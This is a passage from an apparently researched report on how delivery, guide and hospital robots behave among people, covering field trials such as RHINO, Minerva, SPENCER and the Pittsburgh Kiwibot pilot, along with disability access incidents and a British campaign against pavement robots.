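A nurse who is fed up with a robot has options that a pedestrian lacks. Nurses at Good Samaritan and Tacoma General mostly stopped giving Moxi work, and managers at Tacoma General noticed how little staff used it. Diligent also employs clinicians, including a former intensive care nurse, to bring medical staff's views into its designs, according to the Catholic Health Association article *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals*. A pedestrian who dislikes a delivery robot cannot reduce its orders, because other people place them.

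Hospital workers do not always speak freely, though. Two of the nurses who talked to Proof News asked not to be named, one for fear of retaliation. The Danish porters who locked robots in rooms were objecting without making a formal complaint, but the kitchen staff had to deal with the consequences and often could not tell whether a fault was technical or deliberate.

The porters were more like street bystanders than the nurses were. They had not asked for the robots and got no help from them, but had to work around them all day. Their resentment supports a point from the English street recordings, that people can make way for a robot without accepting it. It also shows that surveying only a robot's users can miss the people who object most. A survey of the kitchen staff would have missed the porters, and a survey of a delivery company's customers might miss bystanders.

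Timing probably matters outside hospitals too. Oncology nurses objected most when they were busy, and office workers in Seoul were less tolerant on the way to lunch than on the way back. In both places, a robot would have needed to judge how busy people were as well as how far away they stood. The clues it would use to judge this are less likely to transfer, because several people moving quickly may indicate an emergency at a hospital bed but only a rush for a bus on a pavement.

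A hospital manager can also tell everyone what the robot does, hire someone to load it and ask staff to keep boxes out of the corridor. A street operator cannot train passers-by, who change from minute to minute. The arrangements that helped in Danish hospitals therefore offer little guidance on how a robot should treat strangers, although a street operator could copy one of them by having someone nearby to deal with faults.

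Some physical measurements from streets are useful indoors. A robot that brakes without warning is a hazard to the person behind it in either place. But the proportion of pedestrians who swerve on a campus path is weak evidence of how people will move on a ward, where they may be pushing beds and have no room to step aside. Researchers also can't infer from brief encounters on a pavement how staff will feel about a robot that waits outside the same medicine room every afternoon.

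These studies contain very little about patients and visitors, the people least familiar with the hospital. Staff learn where a robot stops and how long it takes to turn, but a patient walking with a drip stand for the first time since surgery has had no chance to learn this and may be unable to step aside.

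## Field trials of guide robots in museums, malls, airports and public buildings

A guide robot has to attract visitors and then drive through the crowd it draws. Designers of museum guide robots ran into this problem in the 1990s, long before anyone trained a robot on human preferences. Most people who met the delivery robots in Arizona and Seoul were on their way somewhere else, whereas museum visitors have time to spare, and some come to see the robot.

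### RHINO and Minerva

In May 1997 a robot called RHINO spent six days giving tours of the Deutsches Museum Bonn. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports that more than a hundred people surrounded it at times. Some visitors blocked its way for long periods. Others tried and failed to drive it towards a staircase that its sensors could not detect, or to make it lose track of its position by lining up like a wall.

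When something blocked its path, RHINO first slowed down, and if the obstacle was not on its map, it blew a horn. Then it looked for a way round. If there wasn't one, it turned away after a few seconds and took a different route. Its cameras pointed in the direction it was trying to go, which gave people a clue to its next move.

The museum robot's horn backfired because many visitors, amazed that the robot had noticed them, kept stepping in front of it to hear the sound again. In Seoul, delivery robots used a horn to move pedestrians out of the way. The same signal can have opposite effects because commuters usually want to get past a robot, while museum visitors may want it to react to them.

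The software also had only a rough method for detecting people. It compared its distance readings with the map and treated anything unexpected as probably a person, so the robot would probably also have sounded its horn at a stool that a visitor had moved. Visitors in Bonn often left stools near the exhibits.

RHINO operated for 47 hours and travelled 18.6 kilometres, which is about 14 hours of driving at its average moving speed of 36.6 centimetres per second. It had six collisions with obstacles, all at low speed and without damage. Burgard and colleagues blamed one on a software failure and the others on hardware faults and gaps in the hand-made map. The robot fulfilled 99.75% of tour requests, but that figure doesn't measure whether visitors stepped aside or blocked its way.

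The team concluded that a robot's safety must not depend on people cooperating. They also found that most visitors they interviewed cared more about how the robot interacted with them than about how well it navigated. A visitor's overall rating of a guide robot may therefore be a poor measure of whether it passed people considerately.

Minerva, RHINO's successor, worked at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in Washington for two weeks in 1998. *MINERVA* (Thrun, Bennewitz and colleagues, 1999) describes the robot's face, which had a movable mouth and eyebrows. It smiled while the robot's path was clear. If people kept blocking the robot, its expression became angry and its requests more insistent. Unlike a horn, the face showed visitors that they were causing a problem and that moving aside would end it, though some may still have enjoyed making the robot look angry.

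Minerva also learned from the public how to attract people between tours. It tried different combinations of facial expression, gaze and sound for about a minute at a time, and friendly expressions worked best. A reinforcement-learning algorithm rewarded the robot when people came closer and gathered round, so no raters had to watch clips.

That reward is almost the opposite of the one in *SACSoN*, by Hirose and colleagues, which penalised a robot for changing people's paths. Every visitor who walked over to Minerva counted as a success, although each one made it harder for the robot to leave. A guide robot would need to switch from attracting people to keeping out of their way when a tour begins, and visitors who only want to reach the next gallery would prefer it to keep out of their way throughout.

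### SPENCER at Schiphol

Researchers and companies in five European countries designed SPENCER, a person-sized robot, to lead transfer passengers through Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. In *SPENCER*, Triebel, Arras and colleagues (2015) planned to write the more complex social norms by hand, using the results of user studies, and to have the robot learn simpler ones from demonstrations.

Researchers recorded video at Schiphol on two consecutive days to find out what social norms passengers followed. Passengers tended to keep clear of the floor in front of information screens, so a robot should not drive between a screen and the people reading it. A planner that detects only people would treat that floor as free space. The researchers also noticed that groups tend to walk in rows of two or three. The gap between two rows of a family may be wide enough for a robot, but driving through it would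 split the family up.

In an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina, respondents preferred a robot to stay outside the zone that people reserve for intimate contact, but Chinese respondents accepted a closer approach than the others did. An airport robot encounters all these groups and cannot reliably tell where each person grew up. Even if it could, a country's average is a poor guide to one passenger's preference, so it is probably safest for the robot to keep the larger distance from everyone.

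The team used inverse reinforcement learning to teach the robot not to cut through groups. The resulting cost map penalised driving near people and crossing the line between two people who belonged together. If driving between two friends saves 2 metres but adds a penalty equal to 5 metres of travel, the planner goes round them. The robot could learn this only because the researchers included social links among the quantities that the algorithm could weigh.

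The norm depends on knowing who is with whom. SPENCER's software inferred this from people's relative speed, direction and distance. Two strangers walking side by side in a busy terminal can look like a couple by those measures, and children who have run ahead can look unrelated to their family.

Triebel and colleagues tested the learned behaviour in simulated crowds because tests with large real crowds would have cost too much. They also taught the robot another norm, how to approach people, starting with a single person and 11 demonstrations from an expert. Approaching a group is more difficult. Mohamed Chetouani, who worked on this part of the project, told CNRS News that it was "too complex to be written as rules" (*Navigating the Crowd with SPENCER*, 2016). His team used motion-capture recordings of people to teach the robot how to do it.

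Several of SPENCER's other social behaviours were the designers' own choices. The robot turned its head before changing direction, to signal the turn. It also turned its head towards people walking towards it to show that it had detected them, although its cameras could see them without this movement. When it had to approach someone, it slowed down and tried to enter the person's field of view.

It could also speed up slightly when its passengers were late, to encourage them to walk faster. This helps the passengers but gives everyone else less time to react. A guide robot and the family following it might form a line five metres long, which takes five seconds to pass a crossing point at 1 metre per second. Someone crossing the hall has to wait or cut through the family, so the robot may delay bystanders without coming near them.

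The early guiding software treated a whole group as following if at least one member was behind the robot. This prevents needless stops when the sensors lose sight of someone, but the robot could also keep going when a child falls behind, as long as a parent keeps up. The researchers were also working on identifying a group's spokesperson, partly by height, since the others would probably follow that person.

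KLM tried the robot with real passengers at the end of March 2016. Michiel Joosse and Vanessa Evers reported in *A guide robot at the airport* (2017) that it guided nine groups. Kai Arras, the project manager, said it had operated "safely and without disruption", according to Örebro University's *Spencer*. Nine groups are too few to support much of a claim about disruption, since even nine perfect trips would be statistically compatible with trouble on up to about 28% of trips.

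The trial shows that the mapping, tracking and planning software could work together in a crowded airport, which was a considerable engineering task. It is weak evidence about the learned norms, because hand-written rules controlled much of the robot's behaviour and nine trips were too few to separate their effect from that of the learned cost map. The University of Twente said in *Robot Spencer accompanies first passengers at Schiphol airport* that its researchers were still investigating which speeds, distances and attitudes passengers would find acceptable.

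Joosse's doctoral thesis, *Investigating positioning and gaze behaviors of social robots*, brought together nine laboratory and field studies and offered more practical advice. Joosse concluded that a guide's distance from a group and its gaze direction should be human-like "to an extent". The qualification matters because a guide leading a family has to watch where it is going and also show them that it knows they are there. A human guide does this by glancing back, but a robot with cameras on every side needs to turn its head only to reassure people.

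### Children in a shopping mall

In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) observed a child-sized humanoid robot on wheels as it patrolled a mall in Japan. Children often stood in its way. When it politely asked them to let it through, some stayed where they were or moved to block it again. Some insulted, kicked or punched it.

The researchers counted persistent obstruction as abuse, along with insults and violence. Their statistical model estimated the risk of abuse from how long the children had been interacting with the robot, how many other pedestrians were around and whether adults were present. Children on their own in a quiet part of the mall were the most likely to abuse the robot.

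The robot combined this model with a simulator that predicted where people would walk next, so it could compare the risk of staying with the risk of moving elsewhere. For example, if it hypothetically had a 20% chance of being abused in a quiet corner and a 5% chance if it moved towards a group of adults, it would leave before the children became aggressive. It told adults from children by height, with the dividing line at 1.4 metres.

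In a field test in a mall, the robot received less abuse when it used this strategy. This is direct evidence that a model fitted to public encounters can improve a robot's behaviour among the public. The test does not show that the model would work in another mall, where children and adults might behave differently.

Over 13 days, researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine whom they had seen seriously abuse a robot in a mall. Most had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed abusing it. For these children, a polite request to move may have rewarded blocking the way, as RHINO's horn did. A more expressive complaint could make blocking the robot even more fun, which is a reason to doubt that Minerva's angry face would work here.

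Moving towards adults avoids that problem because the robot leaves, but it relies on shoppers to supervise the children without asking them. Most shoppers only have to be there, which is a very small accommodation, but a parent who has to tell off someone else's child has a harder job. Adults can also draw children to the robot. When researchers took the humanoid robot Pepper to a mall for a day, children quickly surrounded it if other people, especially adults, were already interacting with it.

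The height rule could also make the robot avoid people who need its help. Many wheelchair users are under 1.4 metres tall when seated, so the robot could mistake them for children and move away. It would also move away from a lost child who approached it alone. An operator could reduce these errors by programming the robot to respond to repeated blocking instead of height, although it would then be obstructed for some time before it left.

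### Avoiding shoppers as a pedestrian would

Most shoppers who meet a robot just want to get past it. In *Towards a Socially Acceptable Collision Avoidance for a Mobile Robot*, Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues (2014) asked whether a robot would do better among shoppers if it avoided people the way people avoid each other. They used a mathematical model of pedestrians to steer the robot.

The model is a version of the social force model, which treats a person's movement as the result of pushes and pulls. The destination pulls the walker forward, while other people and walls push the walker away. In the original model, the push depends mainly on how close people are now. Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2011) had developed a version for the conditions in places such as malls, in which the push depends on how close people are going to be. In simplified form, its strength is

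push = A × (v / t) × exp(−d / B)

Here v is the walker's speed, t is the time until the two people will be closest if neither changes course, and d is how far apart they will be at that moment. A and B are constants that researchers fit to recordings of real pedestrians.

If a shopper and a robot are due to pass 50 centimetres apart, the push is twice as strong 2 seconds before they pass as it is 4 seconds before. With B at 0.7 metres, it is also about twice as strong for a predicted gap of 50 centimetres as for one of a metre. The robot therefore starts to correct its path slightly while the shopper is still some way off. If the shopper adjusts too, the predicted gap widens and the push weakens, so each makes part of the correction. The delivery robots in the English street videos rarely made such early corrections.

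In two-hour field trials, Shiomi and colleagues compared their system with traditional collision-avoidance methods, which treat pedestrians as moving obstacles and plan paths to avoid them. Pedestrians found the new system comfortable, and it navigated more safely than the traditional methods.

Imitating ordinary walking was safer than using a method built to avoid every collision. The researchers attribute this to their robot fitting in better with the behaviour of the crowd. A traditional planner usually predicts that a shopper will carry on in a straight line, but the shopper has seen the robot and is about to move as well. If both need to shift 30 centimetres and the robot swerves by 60, it may end up in someone else's way. If both swerve to the same side, they have to try again at closer range.

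Of all the published trials of robots among the public, this one comes closest to directly testing whether a norm drawn from people walking near other people transfers to robots, because the researchers could compare one avoidance method with another among real pedestrians. Nguyen and colleagues' MuSoHu recordings raised the question of whether such a norm would suit a robot that cannot turn its shoulders or return a glance. The norm appears to suit such a robot for ordinary passing in a mall.

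How far the result generalizes is less certain. Two-hour trials can reveal common awkward encounters but not rare injuries. The model suits places where people have room to move sideways, which a 1.5-metre pavement may not provide. The system also learned nothing from ratings or from demonstrations of robot driving, so its success is not evidence that a reward model or a cloned policy would work. The model is a fairly simple formula with a few fitted constants, which may be one reason it worked outside the laboratory. It has less capacity than a large network to pick up patterns peculiar to its training data.

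The formula also cannot represent a child who wants to be in the way, because it assumes that everyone is going somewhere and would prefer not to collide. Shiomi's group had already encountered this problem when they built a simulator for testing robots. Some people avoided a robot as an obstacle and others approached it out of curiosity, so the researchers observed shoppers' reactions to one and added them to the simulation. Cameras in Bonn later recorded the same mixture of avoidance and attraction.

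### Robots that guide blind people

A blind person guided by a robot depends on it far more than a sighted museum visitor does. The AI Suitcase, a robot for blind people, looks like carry-on luggage and steers through a building while the user holds its handle. Takagi, Naito and colleagues (2025) write in *Field Trials of Autonomous Navigation Robot for Visually Impaired People* that it grew out of CaBot, a project that began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2017. They present it as an alternative to staff escorts, guide dogs and travelling with only a white cane in unfamiliar places.

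A robot guiding a blind person has to leave room for both of them. A gap wide enough for a suitcase may be too narrow for the person holding it, and a sudden swerve that would be harmless for a robot travelling alone could pull the user into a doorframe. When the robot stops, a sighted follower can look past it and notice a queue, but a blind follower needs the robot to explain why it stopped.

In *How Users, Facility Managers, and Bystanders Perceive and Accept a Navigation Robot*, Kayukawa, Sato and colleagues asked 12 blind people to use the robot in an office building and then discuss it in focus groups. They also surveyed 300 sighted people online and interviewed 15 facility managers from six organisations, and found that the three groups had different concerns.

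Many of the blind participants liked that the robot blended in. One told Kayukawa and colleagues that it looked like a natural, stylish suitcase, and that they preferred "not to be recognized as visually impaired". But participants also foresaw trouble if the robot ran into someone who did not realise its user was blind. A bystander who sees a traveller with luggage expects the traveller to look ahead and also step aside. If the bystander moves only half of the way, the robot has to make the rest of the adjustment.

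A flashing light or a large sign would warn bystanders, but it would take away the privacy that the user wanted. Better path planning can reduce this conflict between legibility and the user's wishes, but not eliminate it. Bystanders would have less need to know about the user if the robot always made enough room by itself, but it can't always do that in a crowd.

Sighted respondents to the online survey were generally willing to accept the robot when it was guiding a blind person. The facility managers, who are responsible for everyone in the building, worried more about its cameras and their customers' privacy. But the robot uses its cameras partly to detect and avoid bystanders, so restricting the cameras may make it worse at keeping out of their way.

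Kayukawa's team then tested a guide robot in a science museum during opening hours. *Enhancing Blind Visitor's Autonomy in a Science Museum* reports that blind participants could explore safely and independently. They chose exhibits, listened to short descriptions on the way and could call museum staff for help. In focus groups, they asked for more precise guidance within each exhibit. They preferred calling staff with particular questions to having an escort the whole time.

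The researchers also questioned 108 sighted visitors. All but one agreed that museums should introduce assistive robots, and only three found the blind visitor and robot disruptive. Ninety-three saw no safety risk. Eighty-five accepted the outward-facing camera even without a guarantee about what would happen to the recordings. The other 23, about a fifth of the sample, did not, and a manager would have reason to take their objection seriously despite the favourable overall response.

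These figures are much more favourable than the hospital porters' view of their robots, but the questions were different. It is hard to tell a researcher that a blind person should not have help in a museum, so visitors may have been judging the robot's purpose as much as the way it moved. Most had probably met it only once, and science museums attract people who like new technology. Even if the answers were sincere, they would be a poor guide to how commuters would treat the same robot in a station at rush hour.

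Whether a behaviour is rude can also depend on its purpose. *BBeep* (Kayukawa, Higuchi et al., 2019) describes a suitcase that tracked nearby pedestrians and made a sound when it predicted a collision with its blind user. In trials at an international airport, the sound significantly reduced the number of imminent collisions. Its timing affected people's paths more than the type of sound did. Pedestrians also made way for the honking robots in Seoul, but here they were doing it for a person who could not see them coming, which most people would think a fair request. To learn this difference, a reward model trained on clips of robots and pedestrians would need information about who was using the robot.

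Visitors to Expo 2025 in Osaka could try the AI Suitcase throughout the six-month fair, where it moved through crowds rather than quiet buildings. A fair is still a relatively easy place to test a robot, since people go there to see new machines and staff are close by. There do not yet seem to be any published measurements of how far the surrounding visitors moved aside or how they felt about it.

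### Staff, companions and the room people give

Guide robots usually have people nearby who know how they work. RHINO's developers were in the museum with it, and blind visitors in the science museum could summon staff. An attendant can free a stuck robot, tell a visitor where to stand or discourage a child from kicking it. Brščić's finding about adults suggests that an attendant's presence alone could reduce abuse. The same robot might do worse when the museum is short of staff.

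A delivery company could not easily use attendants as these trials did, because paying someone to walk beside every robot would defeat the robot's purpose. Guide trials therefore give optimistic evidence about sidewalk robots, particularly about obstruction. Their evidence on passing and crossing is more reliable, because attendants have less influence there.

The person following the robot also makes the measurement harder to interpret. If a shopper steps aside for a suitcase and its owner, the shopper may be making way for the owner. Kayukawa and colleagues designed their online survey to compare a robot guiding a blind person with one moving alone, but survey answers do not show how much room people would give in person. Karnan and colleagues' campus recordings have the same problem, because a driver walked two metres behind the robot.

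An experiment could separate people's responses to the robot from their responses to its user by sending the same suitcase robot along the same corridor, under the same navigation policy, in three conditions: alone, with a sighted person holding the handle, and with a blind person holding the handle and carrying a visible white cane. A ceiling camera would record how far passers-by moved aside each time. If they gave the most room to the person with the cane, a robot trained on recordings from guide trials would plan for space that people may not give it when it travels alone.

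## Interviews, surveys and online videos

Cameras can record how far a pedestrian moved aside for a robot, but researchers have to ask the pedestrian whether they minded. Street interviews, online comments and opinion polls record what people think of robots they did not choose to meet. These sources are only an indirect test of learned norms, because people are reacting to a whole delivery service and seldom know whether software or a remote operator is driving the robot.

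### A pilot in Pittsburgh

In 2021 the city of Pittsburgh ran a six-month trial of Kiwibot's robots to find out how residents would react before such machines became common. A team from Carnegie Mellon University observed the trial and published its findings in *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023). The robots weighed 34 pounds (15 kilograms) empty, displayed eyes on a screen and carried a 1.2-metre flag. No more than three were out at once.

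Residents placed only nine orders, and Kiwibot added 1,400 simulated deliveries with empty robots so that the robots would meet more people. The researchers watched 25 hours of operation over 16 visits and interviewed eight passers-by. They sat or stood along the route instead of walking behind the robot, so their presence probably affected pedestrians less than the camera crew did in the English street recordings.

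The city had held ten outreach events, but many pedestrians did not know what the robots were for and made up explanations. A woman at a bus stop told two others that the robot carried pizza, which she thought was an expensive way to deliver it. A house painter had heard that it delivered the post. A builder complained that it had gone up and down the street all day and "hasn't made a single delivery". This was probably true, since fewer than one trip in 150 was for a real customer.

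A code on top of the robot linked to the city's explanation, but people had to stand over the robot while it was stopped to scan it, and the researchers never saw anyone do so. Confusion about the robot's purpose could affect how people move as well as what they think. A pedestrian might step aside more willingly for a robot they believe is carrying someone's medicine than for one that seems to be driving around empty.

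When someone came close, the robot stopped and waited for them to move. One woman in a wheelchair who met a robot on a crossing gave it 5 out of 5 for safety because it did this. She had worked out that "it will stop until you move and then it will keep going".

The same rule let children keep the robot from moving. It stopped in front of a mother and four children, who gathered round and bent down to look. The children stayed for about another minute after the mother told them to walk on. On another day, two boys pushed one robot along the pavement, then stood in front of a second and asked if it could hear them. A Kiwibot employee eventually came over and ended the encounter.

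Encounters between dogs and robots affected people further away. One woman moved into the road to keep her two barking dogs away from a robot. A cyclist swerved round her, and two pedestrians behind her slowed down. Measuring the robot's distance from the nearest person would not have captured the cyclist's swerve, which was a reaction to the woman.

The researchers saw no collisions or near-collisions, but the trial's records list 17 incidents involving other people, including one collision with a seated café customer and seven cases of someone kicking a robot. Many routes followed wide or quiet pavements, and the robots did not operate during heavy rain and snow, so the trial is weak evidence about busier streets or winter conditions.

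### What people post on TikTok

Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024) used TikTok videos to study a wider range of places and robots in *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*. Their search in November 2022 found 612 videos. They kept 117 after excluding videos such as duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes and heavily edited clips. They also analysed 2,067 comments, with at most 50 from each video.

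In 89 of the videos, poor communication by the robot caused confusion or could have done so. Yu and colleagues sorted these scenes into five types:

- A robot gets stuck, for example at a kerb or behind a scooter, and people cannot tell whether they should help.
- A robot stops or turns for no visible reason. One person decided, "It sees me, so it stopped", although nothing in the video confirmed this.
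- A robot waits at a junction and others misread the wait. Three out of five drivers stopped for one robot that had shown no sign of crossing.
- A robot meets people at close range and it is unclear who should give way. In one video, three friends broke off their conversation and scattered as a robot approached.
- A robot breaks a rule or convention. One drove past police tape into a crime scene, and another joined a marching band.

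The unexplained stops and scattered friends in the videos closely resemble scenes from Milton Keynes and Northampton. The videos come from other places and show several makes of robot, so the resemblance is useful confirmation.

Online videos cannot show how often the events in them happen. Yu's team searched for "delivery robot" with the words "lost" and "why", which favours robots in difficulty. People also post what they find funny, alarming or touching, and have little reason to post a robot driving past without incident.

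The proportions in the videos could be very misleading. For example, passers-by helped in 13 of the 14 videos (93%) in which a robot could not continue by itself. If people actually helped only 30 out of 100 stuck robots, but a rescue was 30 times as likely to end up on TikTok as a robot that everyone ignored, rescues would still make up 93% of the videos (900 out of every 970). In many of the rescues, the helper was the person filming.

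The comments also come from a selected group, people who watched a robot video and chose to comment on it. Ninety-six comments called the robots cute or something similar, and 12 called them scary, creepy or something similar. Commenters can like a robot in a video without having to get past it. In one video, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way round a robot. One commenter asked, "Can she not give way?", while two others thought the robot should have given way to her.

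### When strangers free a stuck robot

Dobrosovestnova and colleagues spent four days observing delivery robots on snowy pavements in Tallinn. According to *Sharing the Sidewalk* and Yu and colleagues, most people reacted warmly, and some freed robots stuck in the snow. But some people on social media complained that passers-by were giving the delivery companies free labour and that stuck robots were obstructing the pavement.

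Helping a robot can be a kindness. One woman in Pittsburgh spoke softly to a trapped robot, lifted it out, patted it and walked away smiling. In the TikTok videos, all eight people whom a robot thanked for their help replied politely, and most seemed delighted.

But people can enjoy work that a company ought to pay for. Suppose 100 robots each get stuck once a day and strangers free 80 of them, spending a minute on each, or 80 minutes in total. If an employee would have needed 20 minutes to reach and free each robot, the company saves almost 27 hours of paid work every day. No single helper loses much, but the company could run its service with several fewer employees.

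A reasonable way to judge whether passers-by are doing a favour or the operator's work is to consider what would happen if nobody helped. Someone who lifts a robot is doing a favour if an employee is nearby and the robot is out of the way, but is doing part of the operator's job if the operator has cut its staff because it expects strangers to step in. Help is also less voluntary when the robot is blocking someone's path.

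Robots can ask for help. Late in the Pittsburgh trial, a robot caught in a grate sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME", and a woman on the phone nudged it free with her foot. The message made the problem clear to her, which earlier robots had failed to do. But the researchers ask whether a robot that acts as if it is in danger manipulates people. A plainer message could say that the robot is stuck and that staff are on their way.

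People who help robots also expect some response. At the University of California, Los Angeles, bystanders cleared discarded electric scooters from the path of several stuck Starship robots, then became irritated when the robots did not react, according to The Star's *Kicks pranks dog pee the hard life of food delivery robots* (2022).

### Kerb ramps, canes and room to pass

A wheelchair user blocked by a 35-kilogram robot may be unable to lift it or get round it. Most wheelchair users get on and off a pavement at a kerb ramp, where the pavement slopes down to the road. Inclusive Public Space's *UK Guide for Members of the Public* warns that getting on and off pavements is unsafe or impossible for many disabled people.

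Whether people can pass a delivery robot depends on how much of the pavement is clear of lamp posts, bins and café tables. A wheelchair 70 centimetres wide would fit through the 95 centimetres beside a robot on a clear 1.5-metre pavement. If a post takes up 30 of those centimetres, the remaining 65 are too narrow for the wheelchair, though a person on foot might still squeeze past sideways.

A pedestrian who can step off the kerb to get around a robot loses a second or two. But if the nearest ramps are 40 metres behind and 40 metres ahead, a wheelchair user has to go back 40 metres and then travel 80 metres in the road.

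Blind pedestrians who use a white cane find obstacles by touch, usually about a step ahead, so they get less warning of an approaching robot than of a stationary object such as a bin. If a person walks at 1 metre per second towards a robot travelling at 4 miles per hour (1.8 metres per second), and the cane reaches 1 metre ahead, they would collide about a third of a second after the cane touches the robot. The robot should stop well before that, but the person cannot know whether it will.

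A robot that stops and waits for a person to move first can leave both of them stuck. Girma (2020), a disability rights lawyer who uses a guide dog, described waiting for a delivery robot to detect a pedestrian and roll away. The robot stayed where it was, and the dog sat down.

*RNIB calls for action on pavement obstructions* (Huseyin, 2025) reports a survey of 1,200 blind and partially sighted people by the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), in which 92% said they had to walk in the road to avoid cars, bikes and e-scooters. The figure shows how little spare room many of these pedestrians already have, though it does not measure the effect of delivery robots.

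### The blocked ramp on Forbes Avenue

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing four lanes of traffic at the University of Pittsburgh. She wrote in CityLab (2019) that a Starship robot sat motionless on the kerb ramp at the far side. It did not cross with the other pedestrians or move when she reached it. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She forced her wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

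The university paused testing less than two hours after Ackerman complained on Twitter. Starship's spokesman apologised and said robots were meant to wait behind the ramp, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). He blamed a mapping error at that junction and said the company had corrected it and was reviewing other junctions.

Starship later changed its position after reviewing footage, and disputed Ackerman's account that the robot had impeded her from reaching the pavement, according to the BBC's *Making AI delivery robots disability-friendly and 'cautious pedestrians'*. But where the robot waited was still a problem, which Starship had acknowledged and tried to fix.

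Two other wheelchair users reported similar trouble that month. Heather Tomko told The Pitt News that she had been unable to pass a robot in the middle of the pavement earlier the same day. According to The Spoon, Alisa Grishman had said that a robot blocked her earlier in October. Three complaints during a limited test make a one-off error less likely.

If Starship's first explanation was right, the failure on Forbes Avenue came from a map, not from a learned policy. Where a robot should wait is still a social norm, and Ackerman doubted that moving the robot would be enough. A robot that waits behind the ramp may block the pavement instead. The university nevertheless resumed testing within days (Schackner, 2019, *After food-delivery robots were benched*).

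In a more recent case in Los Angeles, a delivery robot crashed into a man with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter, according to *Delivery Robots*, a page by Living Streets, a British charity that promotes walking. The one-line account does not explain how the collision happened or include the company's reply, so it is unclear whether the robot misjudged the man's path, failed to detect the scooter or stopped in front of it. The page also says the University of Pittsburgh banned its robots, when the university only paused them, which is a reason to treat the page with some caution.

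### Who the robots learn from

Robots rarely learn from disabled people. The SCAND drivers and MuSoHu demonstrators all recorded their routes on foot. A policy trained on those routes can learn that a person steps down from a kerb to make room, but it has no demonstration of someone travelling along a pavement in a wheelchair. There is no indication that Wang and colleagues sought out disabled raters for FAPL.

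Commercial recordings include whoever happens to be on the street, but some encounters are rare. Lisa Johnson, Starship's head of public affairs, told the BBC that the company had spent a lot of time training its robots to recognise mobility devices, and that they now move out of the way. The robots still struggled to recognise white canes, because these are thin and "the robots don't encounter canes very often".

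If one passer-by in 500 used a cane, a dataset of 4,000 encounters, about the size of HuRoN, would contain only eight people with canes. If blind people began to avoid streets with robots, that number would fall further, and the robots could get worse at recognising them.

Even a robot that recognises a wheelchair could wait on the kerb ramp its user needs. Ratings from wheelchair users might teach the robot to keep clear, but an operator could also write a rule that robots must never stop on a kerb ramp unless a fault forces them to. A rule is probably better than hoping a network will infer this norm from a few examples, because the norm is clear and breaking it can have serious consequences.

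Starship consults disabled people through an advisory panel. Steve Tyler, a blind member of the panel, wants the robot to make a sound so that customers can find where it has stopped. Before the complaints in Pittsburgh, the company had also tested its robots with organisations including Guide Dogs and Disability Rights UK. This did not prevent the problem at the ramp, perhaps because a robot that behaves well in a test can still have a bad map of a particular junction.

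### The campaign against robots on British pavements

In June 2026 Living Streets launched a campaign called Pavement Overload with an open letter to Britain's transport secretary. In the letter, included in its *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026), Living Streets argues that canes and guide dogs cannot reliably detect delivery robots. It adds that when a robot and a pedestrian have no room to pass, neither may be able to leave the pavement, because the robot is programmed to stay on it, a wheelchair user may have no dropped kerb nearby, and a guide dog is trained not to lead its owner into the road.

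By October the charity wanted an outright ban. It cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said delivery robots should not be on pavements, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). Four in five respondents thought the robots might create difficulties for pedestrians who are blind or have limited mobility. The charity did not give the poll's sample size or dates.

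The charity's own campaign page, *My pavements are not for sale*, puts opposition at "half of Britons". Neither account quotes the full question. If the two figures come from the same poll, the higher one may leave out undecided people. For example, if 50% were against, 33% in favour and 17% unsure, excluding the unsure group would raise opposition to 60%. The figures could also come from different questions or polls. Chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point gap in a typical national sample of 2,000.

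Four in five is a large majority, but even someone who supports the robots may agree that they "could cause problems", because a badly parked one might block a wheelchair. The question about whether robots belong on pavements measures opposition better, although many respondents had probably never encountered a robot there.

Other surveys give different impressions because their questions and respondents differ. In YouGov's *Signed, sealed, delivered*, based on surveys in early 2025, 37% of British online shoppers felt negative about robots delivering packages. The question was about a service they might use rather than a robot they might have to walk round. In the small San José street survey, which used questions written by the city, more than 90% of respondents reacted positively.

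Operators reply that familiarity reduces people's fears. Deliveroo's chief executive, Miki Kuusi, told Business Matters that concerns are easy to raise in theory, but that on the street "the reality is that they blend in". After a close call with a councillor's dog in Bristol, Just Eat said it had carried out extensive planning and risk assessments for its trial, according to Hello Rayo's *Safety concerns over delivery robots on Gloucester Road after close call*. Starship's Johnson described the robots as "cautious pedestrians". None of these replies includes figures on how often disabled people have trouble with the robots.

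### Bad manners and objections in principle

Imagining a robot that passes people as considerately as the best human courier helps separate complaints about movement from objections to the robots themselves. Such a robot would address some of the fears that Navi Sunnia of Transport for All, a disability organisation, expressed in support of the campaign. Sunnia said that robots can move into people's path or stop without warning. Better prediction, gentler braking and clearer signals could reduce both problems, and a learned policy might help with all three.

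Sunnia also complained that robots leave disabled people too little space, which better robot behaviour can only partly solve. A robot could wait where the pavement is wider, but only if there is such a place. On a narrow pavement with a steady flow of people, the only fix may be to use a smaller robot, a different route or no robot.

Living Streets also has objections that would remain however the robots moved, even if they gave way to everyone. In *Our pavements are not for sale*, one of its trustees argues that bicycles can already make zero-carbon deliveries, and that technology companies dislike bicycles because they require human labour. The charity also opposes the use of public pavements for private profit.

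Some of the anger is about permission. In its letter, the charity says that Starship set up a robot hub at a scout hut in Sheffield without telling residents, councillors or the council's transport and planning officers. In May, the transport minister Simon Lightwood said that the government had not approved any pavement robot operations, according to the Department for Transport's *Delivery Services* (2026). In July, he said that existing robots operated in partnership with local authorities, which seems to conflict with the charity's account of Sheffield. Councillors in Glendale, California, also said that robots had appeared without warning, and one complained that "no one asked us for permission", according to a 2026 report carried by MyJoyOnline.

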